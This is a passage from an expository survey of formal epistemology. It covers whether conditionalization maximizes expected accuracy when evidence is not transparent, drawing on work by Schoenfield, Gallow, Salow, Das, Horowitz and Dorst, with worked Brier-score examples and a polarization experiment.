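Greaves and Wallace compare plans for which credences to adopt in response to each thing the agent might learn. A plan must assign the same credences in any two worlds where the agent learns the same thing. This excludes the plan of being certain of every truth, which would always get a perfect score but no one could be expected to carry out.

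1. The expected score of a plan is the score of the planned credences in each world, weighted by the agent's present credence in that world and added up.
2. We can group the worlds by what the agent learns. Within a group, the plan assigns a single set of credences, and these have no effect on the scores in other groups. We can therefore look for the best credences one group at a time.
3. If a group contains exactly the worlds where E is true, the best credences for it are those with the best expected score given E. Because the measure is strictly proper, these are the agent's present credences given E.

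Step 3 and the derivation of Reflection both need the partition because without it, E may be true in worlds where the agent doesn't learn E. Schoenfield (2017) points out in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that Greaves and Wallace's result therefore covers only agents that are certain that their possible evidence forms a partition and that they will learn only truths.

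Schoenfield thinks that even ordinary learning can violate the partition assumption. Someone about to switch on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there without her learning it. We could say instead that she would learn that the radio is reporting rain, but static might drown out the report. We could retreat further, to facts about her own experience, but she might fail to notice the reporter's accent or a pause before a word. Small children presumably learn things without having the concepts to describe their experience. To guarantee a partition in this way, a rational agent would have to be certain in advance that it will learn only propositions about its experience, and that it will learn each of these whenever it is true. Even internalists who think that people have special access to their own experience needn't believe this.

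### Conditionalizing on having learned

We can repair the argument by running it with propositions of the form "my total evidence is E". These always form a partition, because exactly one proposition will be the strongest one the agent learns. Step 3 then holds, and the best credences for each group are the agent's present credences given that its total evidence is E. Schoenfield concludes that an agent that learns E should conditionalize on having learned E. When the propositions the agent might learn form a partition, this gives the same result as conditionalizing on E.

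Matthias Hild had already proposed the rule in 1998 under the name "auto-epistemic conditionalization", and had defended it with a Dutch book argument.

CUPS shows how the two rules differ. If the agent learns "not 1" and conditionalizes on having learned it, her credences are 1/3 in cup 2 and 2/3 in cup 3, the same as those of the ordinary contestant who sees which cup Bonnie lifts. The table uses the Brier score to compare the two rules with ignoring the evidence.

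| Response to "not 1" | Credences in cups 1, 2 and 3 | Expected score, all three cups | Expected score, cup 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Conditionalize on it | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Conditionalize on having learned it | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.222 |

An agent that conditionalizes on what it learned is off by 1/2 on two of the cups wherever the ball is, so its score is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. An agent that conditionalizes on having learned "Not 1" scores 2/9 if the ball is under cup 3, which has probability 2/3, and 8/9 if the ball is under cup 2, which has probability 1/3. Its expected score is 2/3 × 2/9 + 1/3 × 8/9 = 4/9, or about 0.444. "Not 3" gives the same figures with cups 1 and 3 exchanged.

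Overall, conditionalization does better than ignoring the evidence, because it rules out an empty cup. But it does worse on cup 2 alone. An agent that moves to 1/2 always gets a Brier score of 0.25, while an agent that stays at 1/3 gets 4/9 a third of the time and 1/9 otherwise, for an average of 0.222 (lower is better). So an agent that cared only about cup 2 would prefer learning nothing to learning something and conditionalizing on it. If the agent instead conditionalizes on the fact that it learned the evidence, this drawback never arises with the Brier score, because that rule minimizes the expected error for each proposition separately.

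### A rule the agent may be unable to follow

Conditionalizing on having learned does suspiciously well in COIN and CLOCK. When the coin lands tails in COIN, the rule makes the agent certain of tails, because the agent would have learned something if the coin had landed heads. In CLOCK, the rule makes the agent certain of the hand's exact position after a glimpse from across the room. The agent's credences about the coin or the hand are always perfectly accurate in both examples.

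An externalist will object that the agent can't follow a rule that starts from a correct description of what it learned, because it can't tell what it learned. Aaron Bronfman raised a version of this objection in 2014. He proposed that when we look for the most accurate update rule, we should consider only rules that the agent can competently carry out.

Schoenfield answers that it is hard to say which rules these are. If they are the rules that the agent can carry out, it may have no way of knowing which they are. If they are the rules that it believes it can carry out, a false belief about its own abilities can change what it ought to believe. Suppose a parent rationally expects to be certain that her child is the best player on the team, whatever the evidence. When the time comes, she is able to see that the child is mediocre. On Bronfman's proposal, she would still have to be certain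 that the child is the best, because she had thought no other response was possible. If they are only the rules that the agent is certain it can carry out, there may be none.

Schoenfield's main reply concerns the kind of ideal agent the theory describes. Ned Hall distinguishes experts who have a lot of information from experts who are good at analysing whatever information they have. Greaves and Wallace ask how a perfect analyst would respond to new information. A perfect analyst who learns P also becomes certain of everything P entails, even if nobody has pointed out these consequences. According to Schoenfield, conditionalizing on having learned P is also just an operation on P, in which the agent forms the proposition that it learned P and conditionalizes on that.

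Externalists should resist this comparison. If P entails Q, then Q is true in every world that P leaves open, so being certain of Q requires no information beyond P. But after tails in COIN, the agent's evidence leaves both heads and tails open, and the operation eliminates heads. To carry it out, the agent would have to be sensitive to a difference between the two worlds that is not part of its evidence. Schoenfield describes an agent that always responds to what it learned under the correct description, and the externalist doubts that an ideal analyst must do this.

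Part of the disagreement is about the word "learned". Schoenfield uses it for what the world supplies before the agent does any reasoning, so the agent may become certain of more than it learned. The examples so far have instead taken total evidence to be the strongest proposition the agent may be certain of. Gallow points out that, on this definition, Schoenfield's rule eliminates the cases it was meant to handle. If an agent may be certain that it learned "not 1", its total evidence is that it learned "not 1", and its possible total evidence forms a partition. Schoenfield's view therefore allows overlap in the evidence that experience supplies, but not in the evidence that licenses certainty.

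If the rational update rule is the one with the best expected accuracy, then an agent that learns P must be certain that it learned P. Schoenfield notes that this requirement applies only once, because the certainty may come from reasoning, so the agent needn't also have learned that it learned P. Changing our account of evidence doesn't avoid the result. Suppose that what the agent ought to believe depends on some other feature of its situation, such as how a wall looks to it. As long as exactly one of the relevant features must be present, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the presence of whichever one it is. So there will always be some class of propositions about its situation that a rational agent is certain of exactly when they are true.

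Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, finds a similar assumption in accuracy arguments for Ur-Prior Conditionalization. This is the view that an agent's credences should always result from conditionalizing its "ur-prior", a starting point that reflects no empirical evidence, on its total evidence. Das argues that such an argument requires the agent to be certain, before it has any empirical evidence, that its evidence will always be true and that it will always have perfect introspective access to that evidence. An externalist can't grant that such certainty is rational, and Das doesn't think internalists can rely on an accuracy argument either.

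An externalist seems to have to give up either conditionalization or the idea that rational updating maximizes expected accuracy. Schultheis calls this choice the Bayesian Dilemma in *Accurate Updating*. Schoenfield thinks giving up the second is the most promising way to resist her own rule. Zendejas Medina argues that an externalist can keep both.

### Plans for E and plans for learning E

Arguments like that of Greaves and Wallace establish which plan is best before the agent learns anything. To get from there to what the agent should believe afterwards, they need a further principle that rational agents carry out their best plans. Zendejas Medina observes that this principle has two versions:

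- An agent that learns E should carry out its best plan for the case where E is true.
- An agent that learns E should carry out its best plan for the case where it has learned E.

The two versions are equivalent when evidence is transparent, but they conflict in CUPS. The best plan is to have credence 1/2 in cup 2 for the case where the ball is not under cup 1, but credence 1/3 for the case where the agent has learned that it is not under cup 1. Hild and Schoenfield rely on the second version, and Zendejas Medina defends the first.

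His reason comes from cases where a plan's condition is true but the agent doesn't know it. A poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand. The next card gives her the best hand, but she can't see the other hands, and the way her opponents are playing suggests that hers is worse. She isn't irrational if she fails to raise. An agent in the bad case, where she is under a perceptual illusion, is in the same position if she has a plan for "I have learned only how things look". This condition is true, but she hasn't learned that it is.

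Zendejas Medina derives the first version from two principles. If new evidence rules out no worlds where p is true, it shouldn't change the agent's preferences among plans for p. And if the agent's evidence entails p, the agent should carry out the plan for p that it prefers. Evidence E rules out no worlds where E is true, and it entails E, so an agent that learns E should carry out the plan for E that it preferred beforehand. The same reasoning doesn't work for a plan whose condition is that the agent has learned E, because opaque evidence doesn't entail that condition.

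He still has to show that the best plan for E is to conditionalize on E. He can't calculate the expected accuracy of the plans for "not 1" and "not 3" combined, because both conditions may be true at once. So he evaluates each plan separately, by pairing it with a plan for the case where its condition is false. If the agent prefers one plan for E to another, and both are paired with the same plan for not-E, it must like the first pair at least as much as the second. The plan for not-E contributes equally to both pairs, so the preferred plan for E must have at least as high an expected value given E. If value is accuracy and the measure is strictly proper, the best plan for E is therefore to adopt the agent's present credences given E, whether or not E is transparent.

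He gives a second argument without making claims about the value of accuracy. Suppose that after learning E, the agent's credence in A will differ from its present credence in A given E, and that it can then buy a $1 bet on A at a price equal to its later credence. The later self will be indifferent between buying and declining. But the earlier self, planning for the case where E is true, strictly prefers one of these because it thinks the price is too high or too low. The later self is then free to ignore a plan that it should carry out, and only an agent that conditionalizes avoids this.

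The agent in CUPS is still not dynamically consistent in every sense. The best plan for "not 1" is to buy the 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if the ball is under cup 2, and the best plan for "not 3" is the same. The agent will learn one of these conditions, so if it follows both plans, it is certain to pay 40 cents for a ticket that it now values at only 33 cents, which is worse than doing nothing.

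Zendejas Medina can accept this because he thinks the two rules are best responses to different facts. Conditionalization is the best response to the fact that E is true, while conditionalizing on having learned is the best response to the fact that one has learned E. He argues that only the first response is about what the evidence supports. The fact that it is raining is hardly evidence that someone has evidence about the weather, even though a person whose evidence includes the rain obviously has some. His argument also assumes that rational agents stick to their plans. He does not prove this and only observes that it would be odd to plan to wear a raincoat if it rains and then take an umbrella instead, giving the rain as the reason for the change.

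### A bad plan and a good disposition

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, also defends conditionalization but thinks it is a mistake to defend it as a plan. People naturally judge a plan in advance, from their own point of view, by the results they expect if they carry it out. When the plan is about what to believe, the relevant result is accuracy. By this standard, conditionalization is not the best plan even in cases that have nothing to do with externalism.

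She considers an agent's plan for what to believe about the colour of a friend's new pet after learning that the pet is a lizard. The agent will carry out the plan only if it learns this, so it should evaluate the plan on that assumption, which already leads to Schoenfield's rule. But carrying out the plan also means adopting the planned belief, so the agent should assume that too. If it is planning a rational response, it should even assume that the response will be rational, and the plan will then not depend on any evidence to the contrary.

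The second assumption, that the agent will adopt the planned belief, can lead to absurd advice. Suppose the agent learns that the pet is a salamander and knows that the shop had a red one and a spotted one. The friend likes the agent to be right and is uncannily good at matching her choice to its beliefs. If it has no opinion, she tosses a coin. Credence 1/2 in red seems reasonable and has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on that proposition. But if the agent planned to become certain of red, the friend would choose the red one and the agent would score a perfect 0. Horowitz takes this to show that a standard suited to plans is wrong for rational belief.

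Judging plans by the results of attempting them, rather than of carrying them out, doesn't vindicate conditionalization either. Suppose a pilot correctly calculates from her instrument readings that she has enough fuel, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. She may get the calculation wrong if she tries to conditionalize on the readings, so trying to suspend judgement may have better results. But conditionalizing correctly would leave her confident, because the readings support her conclusion and the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel there is.

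Horowitz proposes that we treat conditionalization as a disposition, which we can evaluate from the outside. Suppose someone is confident that the pet is green if it is a lizard, but would become confident that it is blue if she learned that it is a lizard. Judged by her own beliefs, this is a bad disposition. Someone who always took into account every fact about the circumstances of her own update would be more accurate than a conditionalizer. But she would be using information she hadn't learned, and Horowitz thinks that this goes beyond rationality into omniscience. Horowitz also reads the poker example as a judgement about which dispositions we expect a rational player to have, rather than about which plans the player must carry out.

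If she is right, it can be rational for the agent in CUPS to conditionalize and also to wish that it wouldn't. Before the reveal, the agent knows that moving to 1/2 on cup 2 will worsen its expected accuracy. Horowitz accepts this consequence. When deciding whether to defer to its later self, an agent should use everything it now knows about the circumstances in which that self will form its beliefs, including facts the later self won't know about its own situation. So conditionalization does not guarantee deference, and anyone who thinks an agent must be able to endorse rational updates in advance has a reason to doubt conditionalization.

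### The screen and the four buttons

Gallow has that doubt. If the agent in CUPS knows that 1/2 will be the rational credence in cup 2 whatever it learns, he thinks it should move to 1/2 now. But conditionalizing on "not 1" or "not 3" would then raise its credence again. The same happens whatever its starting credence, as long as it gives some credence to every cup, so such an agent can't satisfy Reflection here if it conditionalizes. Gallow also objects that conditionalization permits biased inquiry. His replacement rule starts from the possibility of execution errors, which Hild and Schoenfield leave out by calculating a plan's accuracy as if the agent were certain to follow it.

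He describes a room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and the agent tries to press the button with that number. Each button changes the agent's credences, which are displayed outside the room, where the agent can't see them. The buttons are close together and the agent's hands shake, so it sometimes presses a neighbouring button without noticing. The screen represents experience, and the buttons represent the updates in the agent's plan. The story is a simplified version of the unmarked clock in which the hand has four possible positions and the screen shows its position.

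What should button 2 do? There are several tempting answers:

- It should make the agent certain that the screen showed 2. This is conditionalizing on having learned, and it makes the agent certain of a falsehood whenever its hand slips.
- It should make the agent certain that it pressed button 2. This is always accurate, because even a slip produces the belief that fits it.
- It should do both, because a rational agent should be certain that it will never slip.
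- It should only make the agent certain that the screen did not show 4, since 4 is the one number that could not have led it to press button 2.

Each of the first three rules has the best expected accuracy under suitable assumptions about what the agent can choose. Gallow argues that an externalist should reject those assumptions. A plan must take what the screen shows as its input, so the agent can't plan directly for having pressed button 2. It also can't choose to press button 2 whenever the screen shows 2, because it can't stop its hands from shaking. It can choose only what each button does and which button to aim for.

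Let Tⱼ be the proposition that experience teaches the agent Eⱼ, and let Uᵢ be the proposition that the agent adopts Cᵢ, the credences it planned for Eᵢ. Gallow's rule is

Cᵢ(A) = Σⱼ C(A | Tⱼ) × C(Tⱼ | Uᵢ).

To decide what button 2 should do, the agent works out how probable each number on the screen is, given that it presses button 2. It then averages its present credences in A given each number, weighted by those probabilities. Gallow proves that this plan has the best expected accuracy for any strictly proper measure that scores propositions separately and adds up the results. He assumes that the chance of a slip depends only on what the agent learns from experience.

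Suppose the four positions are equally likely, and the agent presses the correct button 80% of the time and each neighbouring button 10% of the time. After pressing button 2, the agent should have the following credences.

| Number | Credence that the screen showed it | Credence that the agent pressed that button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 |

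The 0.66 is the sum of the probabilities of three ways of pressing button 2. Either the screen showed 2 and the agent pressed correctly (0.8 × 0.8), or it showed 1 or 3 and the agent's hand slipped (0.1 × 0.1 each). The agent is certain only that the screen did not show 4. Each of the other buttons likewise rules out one number, so the propositions the agent may become certain of overlap, as externalism allows.

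The gain in accuracy is modest. If pressing each button made the agent certain of that button's number, the agent would score 0 when it pressed correctly and 2 when it slipped, for an expected Brier score of 0.40 over the four positions. Dividing its credence 80/10/10 improves the expected score to 0.34. Ignoring the screen gives 0.75.

### Reflection and the price of modesty

Gallow's rule always satisfies the expectation form of Reflection. The proof assumes that the agent is certain to adopt one of the sets of credences in its plan, though it may adopt the wrong one.

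1. The expected later credence in A is the sum of Cᵢ(A) × C(Uᵢ) over all i.
2. If we replace Cᵢ(A) with the formula, each term becomes a sum of C(A | Tⱼ) × C(Tⱼ | Uᵢ) × C(Uᵢ) over all j.
3. The last two factors multiply to C(Tⱼ and Uᵢ). Adding these up over all i gives C(Tⱼ), because the agent adopts exactly one of the planned sets of credences.
4. What remains is the sum of C(A | Tⱼ) × C(Tⱼ) over all j. Since experience teaches exactly one of the Eⱼ, this is C(A).

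The conditional form can still fail. Button 2 is the only one that leaves the agent with credence 0.66 that it pressed button 2. So, conditional on having that credence later, the agent should now be certain that it will press button 2, rather than 0.66 confident. After the update, the agent's credence that the screen showed 2 is 0.8, but its best estimate of that credence is only 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.56. As Samet's theorem leads us to expect, an agent that can trust its later credences on average may still misjudge its current ones.

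The rule also covers cases that had seemed to need separate rules. Suppose an agent looks at a cloth in dim light and thinks blue, violet and green are equally likely. It usually recognizes the colour but sometimes mistakes one for another. After it updates on "blue", its credences might be 0.7 in blue, 0.2 in violet and 0.1 in green. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. Under his rule, experience directly sets new credences for the members of a partition and leaves the credences conditional on each member unchanged. Gallow obtains the same result by calculating those new credences from the agent's chance of misreading its experience.

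Another example involves a drug that leaves people unable to recognize tastes. An agent has credence 0.2 that someone has drugged it and thinks a pear is equally likely to taste sweet or not. If drugged, it will update on "sweet" or "not sweet" at random. After an update on "sweet", its credence that the pear tastes sweet should be 0.9, which is 0.8 from the case where it is sober plus half of the 0.2 from the case where it is drugged. If instead the chance of having been drugged is one half and the chance that the pear doesn't taste sweet is one in a million, an update on "not sweet" should make the agent almost certain that it has been drugged. An earlier rule of Gallow's gave the wrong answer in this second case because it kept the credence in the drug fixed.

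These results depend on the agent's opinion of its own reliability. An agent that is unsure what it has learned must still have a credence about how often it learns one thing and responds as if it had learned another. If that credence is wrong, following the rule can be worse than ignoring the evidence. Suppose the agent in the room plans for an 80% success rate but presses the correct button only half the time and each neighbouring button a quarter of the time. Its average score is then 0.76, slightly worse than if it had ignored the screen. Reflection does not prevent this, because it constrains what the agent expects, and the agent expects to succeed 80% of the time.

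The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. In the full version of CUPS, an agent that has adopted the "not 1" credences has probability 5/6 of having learned "not 1" and probability 1/6 of having learned "not 3". The formula then gives cups 1, 2 and 3 credences of 1/9, 1/3 and 5/9. This satisfies Reflection, but it leaves some credence on a cup that the agent has just learned is empty. Errors occur only when the ball is under cup 2, so the ball is never under cup 1 when the agent adopts the "not 1" credences. The agent would do better to plan for credences of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, whose expected score is lower, and so better, at 0.444 against 0.469. The formula does not give these credences because it applies the same error rate to every world in which the agent learns the same thing.

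Gallow also gives no advice to an agent that might end up with credences it didn't plan to adopt on any evidence. The more reliable an agent becomes, the closer his rule comes to conditionalizing on having learned its evidence. With a success rate of 99.9%, button 2 leaves the agent with credence 0.999 that the screen showed 2. An agent certain that it will never slip becomes certain of what it learned. Zendejas Medina regards this as the main difference between his view and Gallow's. He accepts that Gallow's rule may suit fallible agents, but he thinks that even an agent that carries out its plans perfectly can be unsure what its evidence is, because its evidence doesn't settle the matter.

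## Inquiries that raise a belief whatever the outcome

An agent that knows which way its credence will move can try to exploit this. Salow imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He doesn't want to deceive himself, so he would need an honest inquiry that produces evidence of his popularity either way. Salow argues that no such inquiry is possible, but that many would be if evidence externalism were true.

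His examples use walls, clocks and bird calls, but the idea is easiest to follow in CUPS. Suppose a friend knows whether the agent is popular. If it is, she hides a ball under cup 2. If it isn't, she tosses a fair coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. She then reveals that cup 1 or cup 3 is empty, choosing at random if both are. As before, the agent learns "not 1" or "not 3" but can't tell which is its total evidence.

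Suppose the agent learns "not 1". This was certain to be true if the agent is popular, but had only a 1/2 chance if it is unpopular. Conditionalizing on "not 1" therefore doubles the odds that the agent is popular, and "not 3" has the same effect. The friend can then repeat the procedure with a new coin toss.

| Rounds completed | Odds of being popular | Credence in being popular |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1/3 |
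| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 8 to 1 | 8/9 |

After ten rounds the odds are 512 to 1, even if nobody likes the agent, and the agent knows this before the first round. An ordinary contestant, who sees which cup the friend lifts, would stay at 1/3. The agent's extra confidence comes from a possibility that the contestant can rule out. After learning "not 1" in the first round, the agent has credence 1/4 that its total evidence is "not 3". In that case, cups 1 and 3 would both be empty and the ball would have to be under cup 2.

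### Bias and Reflection

Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a proposition if the agent expects its evidence to support the proposition more strongly after the inquiry than it does now. The definition concerns evidence rather than belief, so it doesn't cover printing the case against a claim in Comic Sans to make it less persuasive. Salow also excludes inquiries that work by making the agent forget something, and actions that are themselves evidence, such as smoking, which is evidence of future lung cancer.

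Many inquiries that look biased are not. Derek Parfit suggested that people who want to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow answers that someone who expects a one-sided book to contain impressive facts should already have allowed for them, and should lose confidence if the facts are less impressive than expected. Similarly, a juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind, because she knew it would present only incriminating facts. Even tossing a coin until heads are ahead doesn't guarantee evidence that the coin favours heads, since 50 heads and 49 tails are better evidence that it is fair.

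Failures of access would make bias much easier to arrange. The friend could paint a white wall red if the agent is popular and shine a red light on it otherwise. The externalist's account of the red wall implies that a popular agent would become certain of its popularity, while an unpopular one would learn nothing. This case has the same structure as COIN. Salow calls it a no-lose investigation, because it may produce evidence of popularity but can't produce evidence against it. The game with the cups is a sure-win investigation, which produces evidence of popularity whatever happens.

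CLOCK satisfied the expectation form of Reflection when all 60 positions were equally likely, but a change in how the hand is set can make it a biased inquiry. The friend sets the hand to 53 if the agent is popular, and tosses a coin between 52 and 54 if it isn't. At 53, a glimpse leaves all three positions open, so the agent learns nothing. At 52 it rules out 54, and at 54 it rules out 52. If the agent starts with a credence of 1/3 in being popular, its credence stays there if it is popular and misleadingly rises to 1/2 if it isn't, so its expected later credence is 4/9.

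A ban on biased inquiry requires the expected change in credence, C′(A) − C(A), to be 0 for every proposition A. If the agent is certain of its present credence, C(A) is a fixed number, and the expected change is 0 exactly when C(A) equals the expected value of C′(A). So, for an agent that knows its present credences and will match its later credences to its evidence, the ban is equivalent to the expectation form of Reflection.

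An agent that is unsure of its present credences can violate Reflection without any biased inquiry. After tails in COIN, the agent's credence in heads is 1/2, but its estimate of that credence is 3/4. If it knows that it will learn nothing more, it also expects its credence tomorrow to be 3/4. This violates Reflection, but there is no biased inquiry because the agent expects no change. Salow therefore states his ban on biased inquiry as a comparison between expected later support and expected present support, so an externalist can't dismiss a violation as a side effect of the agent's uncertainty about its current evidence.

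Transparent evidence guarantees Reflection, so it rules out bias. Salow argues that, conversely, any failure of access makes bias possible. If the evidence in some world leaves open a world with different evidence, then there are two worlds related as in COIN or three related as in the restricted clock. Suppose an agent knows only that it is in one of those worlds and is about to receive the evidence for whichever world it is in. It can then expect its credence in one of them to rise. The friend only has to set things up so that the agent is popular in that world and not in the others.

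### Giving up externalism or conditionalization

Salow thinks these schemes obviously wouldn't work, and concludes that evidence is always transparent. An externalist might reply that the agent's evidence does improve, but that the agent has no reason to become more confident if it can't tell that this has happened. This reply is plausible for the wall, where the agent doesn't know whether it has received any evidence. It is much less plausible for a sure-win investigation, after which the agent knows that it has evidence of its popularity, even if it doesn't know what the evidence is.

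Another reply is that the friend's preparations stop the agent from learning the wall's colour by looking. Salow answers that the agent may be almost certain beforehand of being popular, in which case trick lighting is no more likely than in ordinary life. He adds that even an ordinary look at a wall is, for the externalist, a no-lose investigation into whether the wall is the colour it looks.

Salow admits that he can't say how to give up externalism without falling into scepticism. Restricting evidence to facts about one's own experience may not help either. Das describes someone who puts a hand under a tap expecting scalding water and, for a few seconds, mistakes the icy cold for heat. During those seconds, she can't tell that she isn't feeling heat. Two sensations that a person might misjudge independently would be enough to create a new biased inquiry.

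Salow briefly mentions a less drastic option, in which access can fail, but a rational agent must always be certain that their own won't. Such an agent would see no point in the friend's scheme. Salow concedes that it is far from obvious why people couldn't suspect such failures in their own case.

Gallow keeps externalism and gives up conditionalization. His rule satisfies the expectation form of Reflection, so an agent that follows it stays at 1/3 however many rounds the friend plays. Conditionalizing on having learned one's evidence has the same advantage. Salow objects that in a sure-win investigation, any such rule must sometimes forbid the agent from becoming more confident in a claim even when the agent is certain that its total evidence now supports the claim more strongly.

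Das derives a similar objection from the principle that evidential support is symmetric. A card that is the five of spades must be black, so learning that a card is black is some evidence that it is the five of spades. Likewise, if being popular guarantees that cup 1 is empty, learning that cup 1 is empty is evidence of being popular, and an agent that stays at 1/3 ignores this evidence.

Both objections assume that the agent's evidence is only "not 1". Gallow's defenders can apply Salow's remark about the juror here, since the agent already knew that the friend would reveal an empty cup other than cup 2. But the juror can tell what the prosecution has presented. The agent in CUPS knows how the friend selects the evidence but not which evidence she selected, so it can't correct for the selection by conditionalizing.

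### Das on guaranteed bias

Das defends both externalism and conditionalization, and accepts that together they make some biased inquiries epistemically rational. He defines bias more narrowly than Salow does. An inquiry is biased towards A only if the agent's credence in A will rise in every world it considers possible. CUPS is biased in this sense but COIN is not, because the credence in heads does not change after tails. If credence in A is certain to fall, credence in not-A is certain to rise, so banning this kind of bias amounts to the Generalized Reflection Principle.

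His main example doesn't need a failure of positive access. An agent is 99% confident that a wall is red and made of sandalwood. It gives credence 0.005 to each of two alternatives: the wall is sandalwood but white under a red light, or it is red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. It is certain that the two tricks are not combined. If there is no trick, the agent learns both the colour and the material, so its credence that the wall is red sandalwood rises to 1. If there is one trick, the agent learns only the genuine feature, which rules out the other trick and raises that credence to about 0.995. The agent therefore becomes more confident that the wall is red sandalwood in every case, including the two in which it isn't.

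Das thinks that such evidence is sometimes not worth having. Suppose the agent must choose between a bet that pays $1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain payment of 99.25 cents. It now values the bet at 99 cents, so it prefers the payment. After inspecting the wall, it will value the bet at 99.5 cents or more and choose the bet. By its present credences, it should therefore decide before looking, even though looking is free and it would respond rationally to what it learned. Das proves that one can construct such a choice for any guaranteed bias by setting the certain payment halfway between the agent's present credence and its lowest possible later credence. He concludes that externalists who conditionalize must give up the principle that free evidence is always worth gathering and using.

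The rise in credence is no longer guaranteed if the agent gives even a tiny credence to the wall being both white and made of ordinary wood. In that world the agent learns nothing, and its credence doesn't change. The inquiry is still biased by Salow's definition, because the credence rises in every other world.

### Dorst on ambiguous evidence

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) also accepts biased inquiries, but requires a rational update to satisfy Value, the condition that the agent never expects to do worse by acting on its later credences than on its current ones. CUPS fails Value. COIN satisfies it, because the agent's credence either moves to the truth or doesn't change. Dorst uses an example with COIN's structure to show that Value doesn't entail Reflection.

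Dorst wants to explain why people can often predict how their own opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between graduate study at Oxford, where most students accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and at Harvard, where most rejected it. He had no view yet, but he could predict which one he would acquire at each university. Salow would suspect that someone in Cohen's position had failed to allow for one-sided sources, but Dorst thinks the shift can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure which credences are rational.

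In his model, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. For instance, P-A-ET becomes "planet". A fair coin has determined whether the string can be completed (heads) or not (tails). If it can, she has an even chance of finding a completion.

| Outcome | Probability | Credence in a word, standard model | Credence in a word, Dorst's model |
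|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Word, but Haley misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Word, and Haley finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected credence | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

In the standard model, Haley learns only whether she found a word. Dorst supposes that she should also respond to whether the string looks "word-like". In this simplified model, a string looks word-like exactly when it has a completion. Haley can't be sure whether hers looks word-like, so after an unsuccessful search she should be unsure whether 1/3 or 2/3 is the rational credence. In every outcome, the credence Dorst recommends is at least as accurate as the standard one. But Haley expects her credence in heads to rise from 0.5 to about 0.58. Someone who gets a completable string only if the coin lands tails expects their credence in heads to fall to about 0.42, so the two can predict that their credences will diverge.

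A single search has the same kind of bias as COIN. The credence always moves towards the truth, but it moves further in one direction than the other. The model differs from COIN in that Haley's credence can fall and the 2/3 doesn't come from conditionalizing. In CUPS, an unpopular agent's credence moves away from the truth. Enough rounds with the cups would persuade such an agent that it was popular, whereas looking at the friend's wall repeatedly never would.

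But a long series of searches with different coins can have an effect more like that of CUPS. If Haley's average credence in heads rises to 58% over many independent tosses, she must become almost certain that more than half of them landed heads. She can predict this at the start, when she thinks a majority of heads is about as likely as not. Value rules out such a series, so Dorst weakens the condition to cover only the questions she should care about, and supposes that she forgets each string but keeps the credence it gave her. She then expects each search, but not the whole series, to make her more accurate about the coins. Salow's ban doesn't apply to inquiries that depend on forgetting, so only the individual searches conflict with it.

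Dorst tested the idea in a preregistered experiment. Each participant received evidence about four coin tosses. For one group ("Headsers"), heads meant a completable string, and for the other ("Tailsers"), tails did. A control condition replaced the word searches with draws from one of two urns. The first urn held a black and a red marble, and the second held two red ones. A black marble therefore proved that the draw came from the first urn, while a red one was weak evidence for the second. Like the word searches, the draws gave lopsided evidence, but it was clear how to respond to it. The reported degrees of freedom imply 228 participants, about 103 of them in the word-search condition.

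After the word searches, Headsers had an average credence in heads of 57.7% and Tailsers 36.3%. This difference of 21.4 percentage points (95% CI: 16.0 to 26.8) was large (d = 1.57), and it exceeded the difference in the urn condition (95% CI: 7.2 to 22.6 points larger). The interaction between group and type of evidence was significant (p < 0.001) and accounted for about 7% of the variance.

The Headsers' average was close to the model's 58%, while the Tailsers moved well past the predicted 42%. The experiment gives good evidence that word searches make people's credences diverge, but it can't show that those credences were rational. People who lower their credence too little after a failed search would produce the same pattern. The urns control for a general tendency to underreact to weak evidence, but not for a tendency specific to failed searches. Dorst also acknowledges that the result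 doesn't show participants could have predicted their own shifts.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ambiguity comes from describing Haley's evidence too vaguely. If she has a credence for every combination of what she might observe and whether there is a word, she can conditionalize on what she observes, and she does not violate Reflection. The post grants that real people can't keep track of so many credences, but treats the resulting shifts as failures of rationality.

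Dorst already answers this kind of objection in his article. He argues that the objection assumes that anyone who can respond to a difference between two situations can also tell with certainty which one they are in. Haley may be sensitive to word-likeness without having that certainty. But, like any agent that can't tell what its evidence is, she must then doubt either what her credence is or whether it is rational. Dorst thinks a rational person can doubt whether her credence is rational, much as a humble person can doubt that she is humble.

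A commenter on the post proposes a bet in which someone buys a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents, and also the right to a $1 ticket on tails after the search. If Haley's expected later credence in heads is 0.52, the commenter prices that right at 48 cents, for a sure profit of 2 cents. The commenter anticipates that Dorst would refuse to sell at this price now, and asks why he would refuse if he expects the ticket to be worth less to him later. The reason to refuse is that Haley will value the tails ticket least when she has found a word, and in that case it really is worthless. Her present credence in tails is 1/2, so the ticket is worth 50 cents to her now.

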